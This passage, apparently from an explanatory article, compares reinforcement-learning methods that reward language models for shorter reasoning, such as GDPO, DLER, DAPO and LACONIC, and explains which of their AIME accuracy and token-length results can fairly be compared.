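| Length reward only if correct, GDPO, 7B | Yes | 12.3% over | 55.4% → 57.7% | Liu and colleagues, *GDPO* |
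| Adaptive multiplier, 1.5B | Yes | Average of 2,462 tokens, budget 2,000 | 51.1% → 50.3%, four benchmarks | Liu and colleagues, *LACONIC* |

Only the four rows from the GDPO paper can be compared closely, because they share a model, a length limit and a training set-up. But AIME has only 30 questions, so the 4.4-point gap between the GRPO and GDPO runs with a conditional reward is little more than one question, averaged over 16 attempts at each question.

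The DLER run started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and had the same limit, but it stopped generation at 4,000 tokens during training, while the GDPO runs allowed 8,000. DLER also reports an average length, whereas GDPO reports a violation rate. DLER's average of 3,230 tokens could mean that almost every answer met the limit or that a sizeable minority far exceeded it.

DAPO's figures can't be fairly ranked with the others. Its model started with almost no ability on AIME and its length limit was several times higher, so most of its gain came from learning to solve the problems at all.

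For the 1.5-billion-parameter models, *LACONIC* gives a fairer comparison because it tests several methods from the same starting point. Its multiplier reached 50.3% accuracy with 2,462 tokens. ThinkPrune, which tightens a cut-off in stages, reached 49.7% with 2,819, and Arora and Zanette's reward reached 47.2% with 3,277, so the multiplier gave shorter and more accurate answers than either. Aggarwal and Welleck's maximum-length reward is hard to rank against the others because its answers were the shortest, at 2,231 tokens, but also the least accurate, at 45.4%.
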